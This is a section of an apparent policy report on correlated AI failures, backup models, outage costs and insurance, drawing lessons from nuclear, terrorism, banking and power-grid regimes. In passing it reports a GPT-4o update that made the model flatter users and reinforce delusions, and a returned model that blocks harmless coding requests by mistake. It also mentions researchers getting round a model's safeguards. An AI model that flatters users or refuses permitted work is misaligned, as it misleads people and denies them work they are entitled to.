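Measuring shared mistakes takes more work. A hospital would run both models on the same records, have clinicians mark the answers, and calculate s, the share of the main model's mistakes on which the backup is also wrong. About 100 mistakes by the main model are enough to estimate s to within ten percentage points. If the main model errs on 2% of records, clinicians would have to check about 5,000 records to find that many. The hospital would have to repeat the test after major updates, and it should plant some false entries in the records to see whether both models repeat them.

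Without new experiments, researchers could make an initial estimate of how often a second model fails when the first one does, because leaderboards already record which models missed which questions. The published studies mostly turn those data into correlations or scores adjusted for chance, which are harder for a hospital to use than a simple failure rate.

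## How large the losses are and who bears them

Even a backup that always works is worth its price only if the failures it covers do enough harm, and whether markets underinvest in it depends partly on who bears that harm. In the hospital example, where the yearly chance of failure is 1%, hospitals underinvest only if outsiders bear more than a third of the total loss. No AI failure has yet been measured well enough to check that share. The best-measured comparison is a software failure unrelated to AI.

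### What the CrowdStrike outage cost

At 04:09 UTC on July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike sent its customers' Windows computers an update with 21 data fields where the software expected 20, according to Actuarial Review, a magazine for insurance actuaries. The computers crashed. CrowdStrike released a fix within about an hour, according to Guy Carpenter's *A Closer Look* (2024), an analysis by a reinsurance broker, but airlines were still cancelling flights days later. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines crashed, but the true number is higher because Microsoft counted only customers who had shared their crash reports, according to ITPro's *Millions of devices bricked and $5.4 billion in losses*.

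The most detailed estimate of the CrowdStrike outage's cost is *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) by Parametrix, which sells insurance against cloud outages. It covers only direct losses at the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft. A quarter of these companies had losses from the outage, averaging $44 million each. Affected airlines lost an average of $143 million and affected manufacturers $6 million. Health care companies lost $1.94 billion in total and banks $1.15 billion. Those two sectors bore 57% of the losses but earn only 20% of the group's revenue.

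Parametrix published its figure five days after the outage, and other estimates differ from it. The software company Guidewire estimated the economic loss at $1 billion to $3 billion, according to Guy Carpenter, while Trout and colleagues put American losses in the low tens of billions of dollars. Estimates of the best-measured case differ by a factor of about ten, partly because they count different victims.

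Insurers paid a small part of the losses. Parametrix expected cyber policies to cover no more than 10% to 20% of the $5.4 billion, because large companies bear the first part of any loss themselves and buy little cover relative to what an outage can cost. Guy Carpenter adds that cyber policies typically pay for lost business only after a waiting period of 4 to 12 hours, and many firms had recovered by then. A year later, insurance industry sources called the financial effect negligible, according to Insurance Insider US's *The legacy of CrowdStrike's outage, one year on*.

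CrowdStrike paid even less. It gave customers about $60 million in credits, according to the Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption*, and the outage cost it about $178 million more after insurance. Even if all that money had gone to the Fortune 500, it would have covered less than 5% of their loss. The companies whose computers crashed bore at least three quarters of the loss.

This split supports both sides of the debate over whether markets underinvest in resilience. Deployers bore most of the measured loss, so they already had a strong reason to prepare. The supplier bore very little, though it could have prevented the failure for everyone by testing the update on a few machines first.

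Failures of this size are also fairly common. CyberCube, a cyber analytics firm, expects the insurance industry to suffer a loss like this once every two to six years. Guy Carpenter counts five mid-sized cyber events between May 2023 and July 2024, which together could cost insurers as much as one very large catastrophe.

Whether a firm should prepare for another event like the CrowdStrike outage depends on its size. If the next event reaches as many firms, a Fortune 500 company has a 4% to 13% chance of losing money in a given year. Less than 1% of companies with cyber insurance suffered losses in 2024, so the typical insured firm's chance is below 0.5%. In the hospital example, hospitals buy a backup unprompted when the annual chance is above 1.5%, and a backup isn't worth its price even to society when the chance is below 0.5%. Hospitals underinvest between those two thresholds. Applying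 the thresholds to other firms is rough because it borrows the hospitals' costs. But it suggests that large firms are most likely to underinvest against a kind of failure nobody has records of, one that reaches as far as CrowdStrike's and comes once every 17 to 50 years.

### The cloud outages of October 2025

On October 20, 2025, two automated systems at Amazon Web Services tried to update the same data at the same time, causing a disruption that lasted up to 12 hours. It began in northern Virginia, Amazon's oldest and largest cloud region. Other regions rely on that one for functions such as checking who is logging in, as CyberCube's *Stress Testing the Cloud* explains, so customers with systems elsewhere could lose service too. CyberCube estimated that the outage reached more than 2,000 large organisations and perhaps 70,000 in total, according to CIR Magazine's *AWS outage*. They included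 Snapchat, Coinbase and the payment app Venmo.

The insured loss was probably about $40 million, with a range of $38 million to $581 million, according to Insurance Journal's *CyberCube* (2025). The $40 million estimate is less than $600 per organisation. Cover for a supplier's outage often starts only after eight hours or more, and it usually has a lower limit than the rest of the policy. If insurers paid the same 10% to 20% of the total loss as after CrowdStrike, that total was between $200 million and $400 million. It was probably higher, because a disruption of 12 hours or less barely outlasts the waiting period, so insurers would have covered a smaller share.

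Nine days later, Microsoft made a mistaken change to the settings of the network service that delivers its customers' websites and applications. A software bug kept its safeguard from blocking the change. The tracking site DownDetector estimated that nearly 20,000 users had trouble, but it relies on complaints, which are a poor measure of cost.

### How often AI providers go down

The figures below come from the reliability records that Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI (2026) publish for their own services, except the earliest Anthropic figure, which comes from Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026). Each figure covers about 90 days.

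| Service | Period | Uptime | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's API | To late April 2026 | 99.05% | About 20 hours |
| Anthropic's API | To June 10, 2026 | 99.17% | About 18 hours |
| Anthropic's API | To August 26, 2026 | 99.46% | About 12 hours |
| Claude app | To June 10, 2026 | 98.82% | About 25 hours |
| Claude app | To August 26, 2026 | 99.36% | About 14 hours |
| OpenAI's APIs | December 2025 to March 2026 | 99.99% | About 13 minutes |
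| ChatGPT | December 2025 to March 2026 | 99.91% | About 2 hours |

Uptime Institute, which studies data centres, calls 99.05% uptime substandard for business software. The two companies' figures are hard to compare because OpenAI averages over all its models, subscription levels and types of error, and warns that individual customers' experience may differ. Neither record contains anything like the hospitals' bad week. A full week offline would have cut a 90-day figure to about 92%.

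Short outages could still lead a hospital to buy a backup. The hospital needs another $50,000 a year of benefit to justify a $150,000 backup. At 99.17% uptime, its model is unavailable for about 73 hours a year, so it buys the backup if short outages cost it more than about $700 an hour. A week-long failure costs it about $60,000 an hour. Short outages cost much less per hour because staff can put off the work, but they could easily cost more than $700. At 99.99% uptime, the model is unavailable for less than an hour a year, and short outages would have to cost about $57,000 an hour to justify the backup. Customers of an unreliable provider therefore have much more reason to buy backups than customers of a very reliable one, and those backups also protect them in rare failures if there is room for all of them at once.

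Insurance hardly covers outages like these. On November 13, 2026, errors affected Anthropic's app, API and coding tool for about two and a half hours, according to the company's status log (Anthropic, 2026). Some scheduled tasks ran more than two hours late and others never ran. The errors lasted less than the shortest typical waiting period in insurance policies, so most customers could not have claimed.

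The same log lists a longer failure caused by a fault at Microsoft. From November 12 to 13, Claude's tools for reading Microsoft 365 mail and calendars failed on many requests for more than 24 hours. Claude itself was working for most of that time. A second AI provider would probably not have helped, because its model would have had to read the same mail from Microsoft.

Counting every incident overstates how often two providers fail together. Pingoru, a service that tracks status pages, reports that OpenAI had an incident open for 50% of the hours in June 2026 (*OpenAI Outage History*, 2026) and Anthropic for 52% (*Anthropic Outage History*, 2026). If the two companies' incidents were unrelated, both would have had one open at the same time for about 26% of the month. But Pingoru counts incidents of any severity, including billing faults, and most of them left the models working. An estimate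 of how often a backup fails with the main model therefore needs to exclude minor incidents.

### Harm without a breakdown

In 2025, an OpenAI update caused GPT-4o to flatter its users, but the model kept running. Uptime records would therefore show no problem, and business interruption insurance would not have paid. The harm fell on users, including people whose delusions the model reinforced, and nobody has quantified it. OpenAI's own losses were mostly the embarrassment and work of reversing the update.

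Trout and colleagues note that the worst AI incidents have become more serious, from an invented refund policy in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025 and 2026. Such cases reach court one at a time, but if many result from the same design decision, a provider or its insurer could face those claims at the same time.

The other case without a breakdown is the withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic released them on June 9, 2026, Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, for a small group of trusted partners. On June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals, including those it employed, from both models, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality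 in real time, so it cut off everyone. Its other models stayed available. Some American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 from June 26, and Fable 5 returned on July 1, nearly 19 days after the order, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

Customers responded in several ways:

- **Older models.** Anthropic automatically moved work to older Claude models. Gartner, a research firm, told companies not to rely on that. It advised them to choose a substitute for each task and pause any work that could not tolerate a drop in quality.
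- **Lobbying.** Security teams had been using Mythos 5 to look for weaknesses in their own systems. More than 100 technology executives, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, asked the government to lift the ban, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026).
- **Open models.** Shares in Knowledge Atlas, a Chinese developer of open models, rose by more than 30% on the next trading day, as Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, reports. That shows what investors expected. Chinese models had already overtaken American ones on OpenRouter, a platform for trying different models, so its usage figures are weak evidence that the order made customers switch.

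The withdrawal probably cost businesses little, though Forrester's *Total Recall*, an analysis for corporate clients, gives no measured loss. It points out that the models had been on sale for only three days, so few firms had built them into their products. It also warns that a later order might hit a model that firms depend on, and that the law might forbid the provider from warning them.

Anthropic offered refunds until June 20, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *Fable 5 Refund Window Closes June 20* (2026). A refund returns the fee but does not pay for interrupted work. The model also came back slightly changed, because Anthropic had added a safeguard that sends some security requests to the older Opus 4.8 and blocks more harmless coding requests by mistake. Users complained about the change, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Any firm that had tested the original version had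 to test again.

In December 2025 a power cut darkened traffic lights across part of San Francisco, and many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the road. The cars can ask remote staff for help, but so many did so at once that responses were slow. Waymo suspended the service until the next day. It lost some fares, while drivers stuck behind its cars were delayed without compensation.

### How much of the loss falls on outsiders

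Parametrix, CyberCube and Guy Carpenter all estimate what companies or insurers lost, but not what patients or passengers lost. A rough estimate of passengers' losses is possible for Delta, which lost $500 million and cancelled about 7,000 flights. Suppose each flight carried 150 people, and each would have paid $200 to avoid the disruption, beyond any refund or hotel that Delta paid for. Passengers then lost $210 million, or 30% of the combined loss to Delta and its passengers. At $500 each, their share is 51%. It reaches one third, the threshold in the hospital example, at about $240 each.

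So the outside share could be on either side of the threshold even for the airline with the best-known losses. Delta had a strong reason to prepare, since it lost more than its passengers combined unless they lost about $475 or more each. It still suffered badly, which points to mistakes or poor recovery plans as well as weak incentives.

For hospitals, even a rough estimate of the outside loss requires knowing how many patients had worse outcomes because care was delayed, and the published loss estimates don't include that. Health care had the largest direct loss of any sector in the CrowdStrike outage, and patients often can't wait for care, so its outside loss is probably large. The $20 million per hospital in the example is still an assumption.

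There is even less data on AI failures. Nobody has estimated the total cost of any provider's outage, of the GPT-4o update or of the June order. If the order slowed down security teams, some of the cost may have fallen on customers of companies that attackers later broke into. It would be very hard to trace such a break-in back to a missing model.

### From real losses to catastrophe scenarios

Property Claim Services, which compiles loss figures for insurers, calls an event a cyber catastrophe when insured losses are likely to exceed $250 million, according to Artemis' *PCS designates CrowdStrike as a cyber catastrophe loss event*. CrowdStrike's outage qualified. The likely $40 million loss from Amazon's outage is far below that threshold, although the top of CyberCube's range exceeds it.

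No known AI failure has come close to the threshold. Most outages have ended before policies start to pay, the GPT-4o update didn't interrupt anyone's business, and few firms depended on Fable 5 when it became unavailable. Anthropic's copyright settlement was larger than the threshold, but it concerned pirated books, and no insurer is paying for it. Insurers could also be paying for many small AI losses through silent cover, but nobody has added those up.

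Even the CrowdStrike outage was small by insurers' standards. CyberCube estimates the insured loss at up to $1.5 billion, while Verisk (2026), a risk-modelling company, says insurers should prepare for $171 billion of catastrophe losses in an average year. Concern about AI therefore rests on scenarios, whose assumptions differ widely.

| Scenario | Estimated loss | What the figure counts | Main assumption |
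|---|---|---|---|
| Another accident like CrowdStrike's (Guy Carpenter) | $300 million to $1 billion | Insured losses | A fix comes within hours |
| Ransomware attack on a widely used operating system (Guy Carpenter) | $600 million to $2 billion | Losses that insurance could cover | The attackers hit the system directly |
| Extreme interruption of cloud services (Lloyd's, 2017) | $15 billion to $121 billion | Worldwide losses, insured or not | The interruption is far worse than any so far |
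| Major malicious cyberattack (Lloyd's) | $3.5 trillion | Worldwide losses, insured or not | An attack expected once in 30 years |
| AI catastrophe (Trout and colleagues) | $100 billion, then several trillion | Direct damage, then lost output | The damage sets off an economic slowdown |

The last estimate needs the most care because Trout and colleagues describe it as a worst case, in which a catastrophe with about $100 billion of direct damage triggers an economic slowdown and insurers make it worse by suddenly withdrawing cover. They compare the withdrawal with what happened after September 11, 2001, when the collapse of terrorism insurance held up construction and air travel.

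Both steps of the estimate rest on thin evidence. First, the direct damage would have to be more than 18 times what Parametrix estimated for the Fortune 500 in the CrowdStrike outage. That outage ended quickly for most firms, so a failure lasting weeks, or a deliberate attack on many systems, could plausibly reach that size. Second, if "several trillion" means $3 trillion or more, each dollar of direct damage would have to cause about $30 or more in further losses to the economy. That depends on how insurers, lenders and governments react. If a government promised within days to cover new losses, insurers would have less reason to withdraw and the slowdown might not happen.

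The second step also determines how much of the loss falls on outsiders. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that $100 billion of damage causes a $3 trillion slowdown. That adds $300 billion to the expected loss, so three quarters of the total comes from the slowdown, which hits mostly people and firms that had nothing to do with the failed system. Even if deployers and providers paid for all the direct damage, they would consider only a quarter of the expected loss when deciding how much to prepare. If the chance of a slowdown were one in a hundred, the slowdown would account for less than a quarter of the expected loss, below the one-third threshold in the hospital example.

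## How similar tools worked for nuclear accidents, terrorism, banks and power grids

No AI catastrophe has yet shown whether insurers can price such a loss or whether governments must require precautions against it. Four other industries have faced rare, shared losses for decades, and each has managed them with its own mix of private money and public rules.

### Nuclear plants

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 makes the owners of American nuclear plants arrange in advance to compensate the public for an accident. In return, it limits how much they can owe. The limit helped to attract private investors, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. The money comes in layers, shown here with 2025 amounts:

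| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance for the site | Private insurers, in return for a yearly premium | $500 million |
| Payments after an accident | The owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme | Up to $158 million per reactor, about $15 billion in total |
| Surcharge | The same owners | Up to $7.9 million more per reactor, about $750 million in total |
| Damage above these layers | Nobody, unless Congress provides money | No set amount |

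The first three layers add up to about $16.3 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). If an accident did $5 billion of damage to the public, insurers would pay the first $500 million and reactor owners would split the rest, at about $47 million per reactor. A company with 20 reactors would owe nearly $950 million for an accident at another company's plant. Owners pay in annual instalments (American Nuclear Society), which the law limits to about $25 million per reactor, so collecting the full $15 billion from them would take more than six years.

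The largest test of US nuclear accident insurance came in 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. Insurers were ready to pay by the time the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave. They advanced living expenses to evacuated families, some of whom later returned unspent money. Claims and legal costs came to about $71 million by 2003, roughly half the insurance available, so the owners of other reactors paid nothing.

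The accident at Three Mile Island cost the plant's owner far more than the public received in compensation. The cleanup cost about $1 billion, and the damaged reactor never ran again. An owner's own losses therefore give it a strong reason to be careful, even when its liability to others is capped. The accident also led plant owners to check one another. Within months they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects and rates each plant. The industry's mutual insurer uses these ratings when it sets premiums.

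Nuclear insurers have charged enough to cover their losses, but this doesn't prove that insurers can rate a new risk accurately from little data, as supporters of AI insurance sometimes claim. In 2025 the average site paid about $1.5 million for $500 million of cover. Ignoring running costs, that would pay for an accident using up the full $500 million once every 333 years at each site, or about once every six years across the country's roughly 55 sites, but no such accident has happened.

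Insurers also cannot work out the right price from the accident record. Suppose 55 sites operate for 50 years. If each has a one-in-1,000 chance a year of such an accident, the chance of seeing none is only 6%. It rises to 76% at one in 10,000 and 97% at one in 100,000. A record with no accidents therefore makes the first rate unlikely but does little to distinguish between the other two, although the fair premium is $50,000 a year at one in 10,000 and $5,000 at one in 100,000.

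Nuclear insurers did not need to price the risk accurately. They put part of each premium into a reserve and refund it ten years later if claims have been low, which returns much of any overcharge. They also know the most they can lose at one site. AI insurers could do the same, but they would have to cap their losses per AI provider rather than per client.

The cap leaves the public with the largest losses, and economists treat it as an implicit subsidy because owners don't have to insure against damage above it. In 1990 Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell used insurers' premiums to infer how likely large accidents were, and estimated the subsidy at about $22 million per reactor per year under rules that Congress adopted in 1988. Their method assumes that the premiums accurately reflected the risk. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected an error in the calculation in 1998 and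 got about $2.3 million. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office estimated about $600,000. For 95 reactors, these estimates imply a total subsidy of between $57 million and $2.1 billion a year.

Every American property and liability policy excludes nuclear accidents, and a dedicated policy covers them instead, so no insurer covers them unintentionally through a policy that doesn't mention them, and victims know who pays. The lesson for AI is that exclusions do less harm when the law also requires replacement cover.

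The payments that reactor owners make after an accident would be harder to copy for AI, because three providers would each have to pay more than $5 billion to match the nuclear total. The owners' ability to pay also depends on their other reactors staying open. Japan had shut down all its reactors by May 2012, after the Fukushima accident in 2011. If governments withdrew every leading AI model because of a flaw found in one, the other providers would lose their income just as their payments fell due.

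### Terrorism

Before September 11, 2001, ordinary commercial insurance covered terrorism. The attacks cost insurers about $59 billion in 2024 dollars, according to the U.S. Treasury Department's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026), and reinsurers paid about two thirds of that. Insurers and reinsurers then began to exclude terrorism. Within weeks, insurers were saying they did not know what to charge for it, according to *Terrorism Insurance* (2001), a report by GAO, Congress's auditors.

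Some economists expected the gap in terrorism cover to close without government help. The Congressional Budget Office's *Federal Reinsurance for Terrorism Risks* noted that private cover had also become scarce and expensive after earlier natural disasters, and found some evidence that the new disruption was temporary. Congress still passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in November 2002. The act requires commercial insurers to offer terrorism cover and commits the government to share the losses. Insurers may set their own price, and customers may refuse the cover.

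The government pays only if the Treasury Secretary certifies an attack as terrorism and insured losses exceed $200 million in the year. Each insurer first pays a deductible of 20% of its previous year's premiums in the relevant kinds of insurance. The government then pays 80% of the insurer's losses above that, up to an industry total of $100 billion.

Suppose an insurer that collected $1 billion in premiums faces $1 billion in terrorism claims. It pays the first $200 million and a fifth of the remaining $800 million, or $360 million in all, and the Treasury pays the other $640 million. If the industry's total payments are below a threshold ($58.7 billion in 2026), the Treasury must collect 140% of its spending, here $896 million, through a surcharge on commercial insurance policies. Customers who never bought terrorism cover pay the surcharge too.

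Webel (2025), of the Congressional Research Service, told a House subcommittee that insurers pay nothing in advance for this protection. They charge their own customers for terrorism cover, though often very little, and in 2025 about 31% of policies, measured by premium, included it at no extra charge. The Treasury estimates that insurers have earned about $64.1 billion in terrorism premiums since 2003, excluding captive insurers, and no attack has triggered the program. Those premiums slightly exceed what September 11 cost insurers, before accounting for running costs and inflation. Terrorism cover has therefore been profitable so far, but these figures don't show whether insurers charge the right price.

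The program has kept terrorism insurance available. The insurance broker Aon told the Treasury that terrorism cover for property now costs about 80% less than when the program began, and that far more customers buy it. Aon earns money from selling insurance, but most commercial policies do include the cover, according to the Treasury's own data.

Congress designed the federal terrorism insurance program to last three years while private insurers rebuilt their capacity, but has since extended it four times. The Congressional Research Service (2026) sees little success in developing a longer-term private solution. Private reinsurance for terrorism has grown since 2002, but more slowly than reinsurance for natural disasters.

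Private insurers have nevertheless taken on much more of the risk. Their deductible rose from 7% of premiums in 2003 to 20%, and the threshold for compulsory repayment rose too. In *Terrorism Risk Insurance Act*, a statement to Congress for GAO, Naamane (2025) describes a $50 billion attack. Under the 2014 rules, when the threshold was $27.5 billion, the government would have ended up paying about $23 billion. Under the 2026 threshold, it would recover everything it spent. For an attack of that size, the backstop is now close to an emergency loan, which policyholders repay with a 40% surcharge.

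When the program lapsed in December 2014, exclusions that insurers had filed in advance took effect immediately, according to *Crapo Joins Bipartisan Group of Lawmakers to Introduce Legislation*, from the office of Senator Mike Crapo, who was promoting a bill to renew the program. The lapse lasted less than two weeks, so it shows how insurers first reacted but not whether a private market would eventually have formed.

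The federal terrorism insurance program expires at the end of 2027. The House passed a renewal to 2034 on June 29, 2026, according to Congressman Mike Flood's office (*House Passes Congressman Flood's Terrorism Risk Insurance Reauthorization Bill*, 2026). The Senate passed a different version with the same end date on September 28 (Hemenway, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*, 2026). House leaders scheduled the Senate's version for December 8 (Newsroom America, *House Returns Tuesday to Vote on Postal Facility Namings and Procurement*, 2026).

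Other countries divide the losses differently, according to a GAO comparison based on 2014 data. In Britain, the government gives a private pool an unlimited line of credit and expects the pool to repay it. Spain has a reserve fund for terrorism and other disasters, backed by an unlimited government guarantee. Austria's pool is entirely private, but Austria is a small country that had suffered few attacks.

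#### What terrorism insurance means for AI

The American program already covers some computer failures. For 2026 the Treasury asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imagined attack on data centres in Ashburn, Virginia, that also disrupted cloud services. They estimated about $14.6 billion, nearly nine tenths of it from cyber policies. The government would pay about $4.8 billion and recover all of it through surcharges. The loss estimate omits smaller insurers and liability claims.

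If a faulty update took the same data centres offline, many of the same businesses would stop, but the government would pay nothing. Naamane explains that even a deliberate cyberattack may not qualify, because it may not count as violent or dangerous, the attackers may want money rather than to coerce anyone, and the damage may occur abroad. An AI provider's accidental failure could not meet the motive requirement.

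A backstop for AI would need a trigger based on the size or duration of the failure, and a quick decision. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The TRIA Challenge Revisited* describes a House bill that would give the Treasury 30 days to announce that it is considering certification and another 90 days to decide. Under the same deadlines, a hospital that loses its AI model for a week might wait four months to learn whether the government will share its insurer's losses.

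The Treasury also modelled a ransomware attack on a leading email service used by many customers of 23 small insurers. The average loss is about $20 million a year, or 6% of what those insurers earn from cyber cover. The one-in-1,000-year loss is over $1.7 billion, five times what they earn from that cover in a year. As with the hospitals, the average loss is cheap to insure, but holding a reserve for the extreme loss is expensive. Trout and colleagues want the Treasury to model AI catastrophes as part of the terrorism program, and this exercise is a practical place to start.

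Terrorism cover offers much less guidance on prevention. According to GAO, most insurers control their risk by limiting how much cover they sell in certain areas. An AI insurer could likewise limit how many clients it covers that rely on the same provider, but this would protect the insurer without making any client safer. Naamane warns of moral hazard if a federal cyber backstop sets no security requirements, and mentions a proposal to make the money conditional on meeting such requirements.

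### Banks

Bank regulators rely on capital requirements, described in an earlier section. International rules set the minimum as a share of a bank's assets, weighted by how risky regulators consider each kind. After the 2008 crisis, regulators raised the minimum for shareholders' common equity from 2% of weighted assets to 7%, and set it higher for the largest banks. Shareholders bear a bank's losses first. Losses beyond their equity fall on some of the bank's lenders and then on the deposit insurance fund, which other banks finance through fees.

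The evidence that capital makes crises rarer comes mainly from models. In 2010 the Basel Committee, which writes the international banking rules, combined several models and estimated that raising banks' capital from 7% to 8% of risk-weighted assets would cut the yearly chance of a crisis from about 4.6% to 3.0%. The models are based on few crises, and they assume that banks will not respond by taking risks that the weights miss.

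There is more historical evidence that bank capital makes crises milder than that it prevents them. In *Bank Capital Redux*, Òscar Jordà, Björn Richter, Moritz Schularick and Alan Taylor studied 17 advanced economies from 1870 onwards. Countries whose banks had more capital were no less likely to suffer a crisis, but they recovered faster, partly because their banks resumed lending sooner. However, countries may raise capital when they expect trouble, which would hide some of its preventive effect.

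Some of the rise in capital ratios has hurt borrowers. In 2011 European regulators ordered a group of large banks to raise their ratios. Reint Gropp and colleagues compared these banks with similar ones outside the group and found that the banks under the order raised their ratios mainly by cutting lending, not by finding new capital. When many firms respond to one rule at the same time, their responses can create a new shared shock.

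Common risk weights can have a similar effect on what banks own. Under the older 8% total capital rule, a bank needed $8 of capital for a $100 business loan, $4 for a $100 home mortgage and nothing for bonds issued by its own government. From 2002, an American bank needed only $1.60 for $100 of top-rated securities made from mortgages. The rules therefore gave every bank the same reason to prefer the same assets.

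The evidence on how far banks followed this incentive is mixed. Viral Acharya and Sascha Steffen found that large European banks with little capital were especially drawn to the bonds of weaker eurozone governments, which carried no risk weight and paid high interest. They also found signs of political pressure and of banks favouring their own countries' bonds. In the United States, Isil Erel, Taylor Nadauld and René Stulz found that some large banks held more top-rated mortgage securities and similar assets than they had core capital, while the typical bank held a trivial amount. These banks all faced the same risk weights, so the weights cannot fully explain the difference.

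In a more recent example, American banks had unrealised losses of about $620 billion by the end of 2022 on bonds, mostly government-backed ones, whose value had dropped as interest rates rose. The risk weights measure the chance that a borrower won't repay, so they were zero or low for these bonds. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after it sold bonds at a loss and depositors rushed to withdraw their money, although its official capital ratio was well above the minimum.

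An AI regulator could repeat the same mistake by counting any second provider as full protection, which would in effect give shared blind spots a risk weight of zero. The history of bank capital also suggests that money may help AI users such as hospitals recover from failures, but there is less evidence that it prevents them.

### Power grids

Under a rule called N−1, grid operators must run the system so that it keeps working after losing any one large component, such as a power line, transformer or generating unit. After a blackout in August 2003 cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, Congress made such standards compulsory. Operators also keep enough spare generation ready to replace at least the largest unit that could fail. Customers pay for this spare capacity through their electricity bills.

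The rule doesn't require anyone to estimate how likely a failure is, so it is attractive where data are scarce. But it deals with failures that happen one at a time. Texas, which runs a largely separate grid, held about 2,800 megawatts of reserves, enough to replace its two largest nuclear units. For the winter of 2020–21, its operator expected more than 80,000 megawatts of available capacity and a normal peak demand of under 58,000.

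In February 2021 a severe cold spell hit all of Texas. An average of about 34,000 megawatts of generation was out for more than two days, 12 times the largest loss the reserves could replace. The cold also increased the need for heating, and total demand would have reached about 77,000 megawatts if everyone had been able to get power. The grid came within about five minutes of total collapse, and the operator cut off as much as 20,000 megawatts of demand to prevent it. More than 4.5 million people lost power, and state officials counted 246 deaths.

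Federal investigators blamed about three quarters of the power station failures across the region on frozen equipment or fuel problems. Gas-fired stations made up the largest group. Many gas wells and pipelines had frozen, and some stopped when utilities cut off their electricity, which further reduced the fuel supply to the power stations.

Suppose the state had 80 stations of 1,000 megawatts each, and each had an independent 5% chance of being out of action. On average four would be out, and the chance of losing 34 at once would be effectively zero. That calculation was useless because the stations shared an exposure to cold, so their failures were not independent. The operator's count of megawatts measured its spare capacity, but not how much of that capacity would work in freezing weather.

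Texas had deliberately relied on high prices alone to make its grid resilient, instead of paying power stations to stand ready. During the crisis the price reached its legal maximum of $9,000 per megawatt-hour, hundreds of times the usual level. At that price, a 100-megawatt station running for three days could earn about $65 million. Many stations still failed, even though investigators had recommended protection against cold after a similar episode in 2011. Brazos Electric, a power cooperative, received bills of about $2 billion for the crisis and filed for bankruptcy.

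These prices let power stations earn extra profit by running while others were down, as a hospital could by staying open while its neighbours are closed. This incentive had two weaknesses that could also arise with AI. Owners may have judged another severe freeze too unlikely to justify the cost of protecting their stations, and a well-protected station could still run out of gas because a supplier had not prepared.

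Texas then required power stations and important gas facilities to prepare for cold, and began inspecting them. The grid operator got through later winter storms, including those of December 2022 and January 2024, without ordering blackouts. But those storms were less severe for Texas, and companies had also added solar power and batteries, so it is hard to tell how much the new rules helped.

A hospital version of N−1 would test whether the hospital could keep running after losing any one supplier, including the cloud company behind the AI model. The regulator would not need to know whether the yearly chance of failure was 0.4% or 1%. To avoid the Texas mistake, it would also have to check what the backups have in common, since one power cut could disable five backup providers in the same data centre region.

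### Where AI is worse placed, and where it is better

In all four cases, private firms carry part of the loss, but the largest losses are not left to private pricing. Nuclear insurers cover at most $500 million per site. Terrorism insurers rely on the government, at least for quick cash. Banks have deposit insurance and central banks behind them, and Texas added compulsory standards for its power grid after prices failed. The evidence for pricing is strongest for the lower layers of loss, where an insurer knows the most it could have to pay.

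Precautions came mostly from sources other than insurance. Nuclear plants have government inspectors on site and regular visits from their peers. Terrorism insurance does little to make buildings safer. This makes it less likely that premiums alone would prepare firms for a shared AI failure, although insurers could still enforce standards that others set.

| | Can anyone measure the risk? | How fast does it change? | How many firms are involved? | Can inspectors examine the precautions? |
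|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plants | Partly, through engineering studies and a record of minor faults | Slowly, since plants run for decades | A few dozen owners, 95 reactors | Yes, inspectors work at every operating plant |
| Terrorism | Losses yes, frequency hardly | Quickly, because attackers adapt | Hundreds of insurers, very many buildings | Rarely, as a condition of insurance |
| Banks | Capital yes, shared exposures less well | Within days during a crisis | More than 4,000 in the United States | Yes, through accounts and stress tests |
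| Power grids | Capacity and demand yes, shared weaknesses less well | Over years, apart from the weather | Hundreds of power stations in Texas | Yes |
| AI models | Outages yes, wrong answers much less well | Within weeks or months | A few large providers, very many deployers | Software yes, but few outsiders have access |

These tools are harder to apply to AI than to nuclear power, mainly because AI changes so fast. A nuclear insurer can wait ten years to see whether a premium was too high, since the plant will still be similar. An AI model may be obsolete in one year, so its safety record is weak evidence of how safe its successor will be. AI failures can also be harder to detect than problems on a power grid, where regulators can measure frequency every second. A model that leaves out drug allergies may give no sign of the error.

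Losses are also harder to spread among so few providers. If one of three providers caused the hospitals' $3 billion loss and could pay only $1 billion, its two rivals would owe $1 billion each. Split across 95 reactors, the same $2 billion would be about $21 million per reactor. A larger pool could include the deployers, but then the hospitals would be covering part of their own losses.

The small number of AI providers makes supervision easier. Bank examiners must cover thousands of firms, whereas officials would need access to only three AI providers to cover almost all business spending on AI models. They would still have to check the backups of organizations that deploy the models, but they could start with hospitals and skip most offices.

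Short outages also give AI insurers more data than nuclear insurers ever had. They happen often enough for an insurer to learn quickly which clients switch successfully to their backups. They may not predict the chance of a week-long outage, but they test the same backups.

Software is also easier to repair and test than reactors or power grids. Providers can often restore an earlier version within hours or days, while the cleanup at Three Mile Island took about 14 years. A provider can test a proposed update on a copy of its system, using thousands of old requests, before any hospital uses it. Hospitals can also rehearse losing their main model, but nobody can safely melt down a reactor to test its emergency plan or create a freeze to test the Texas power grid.
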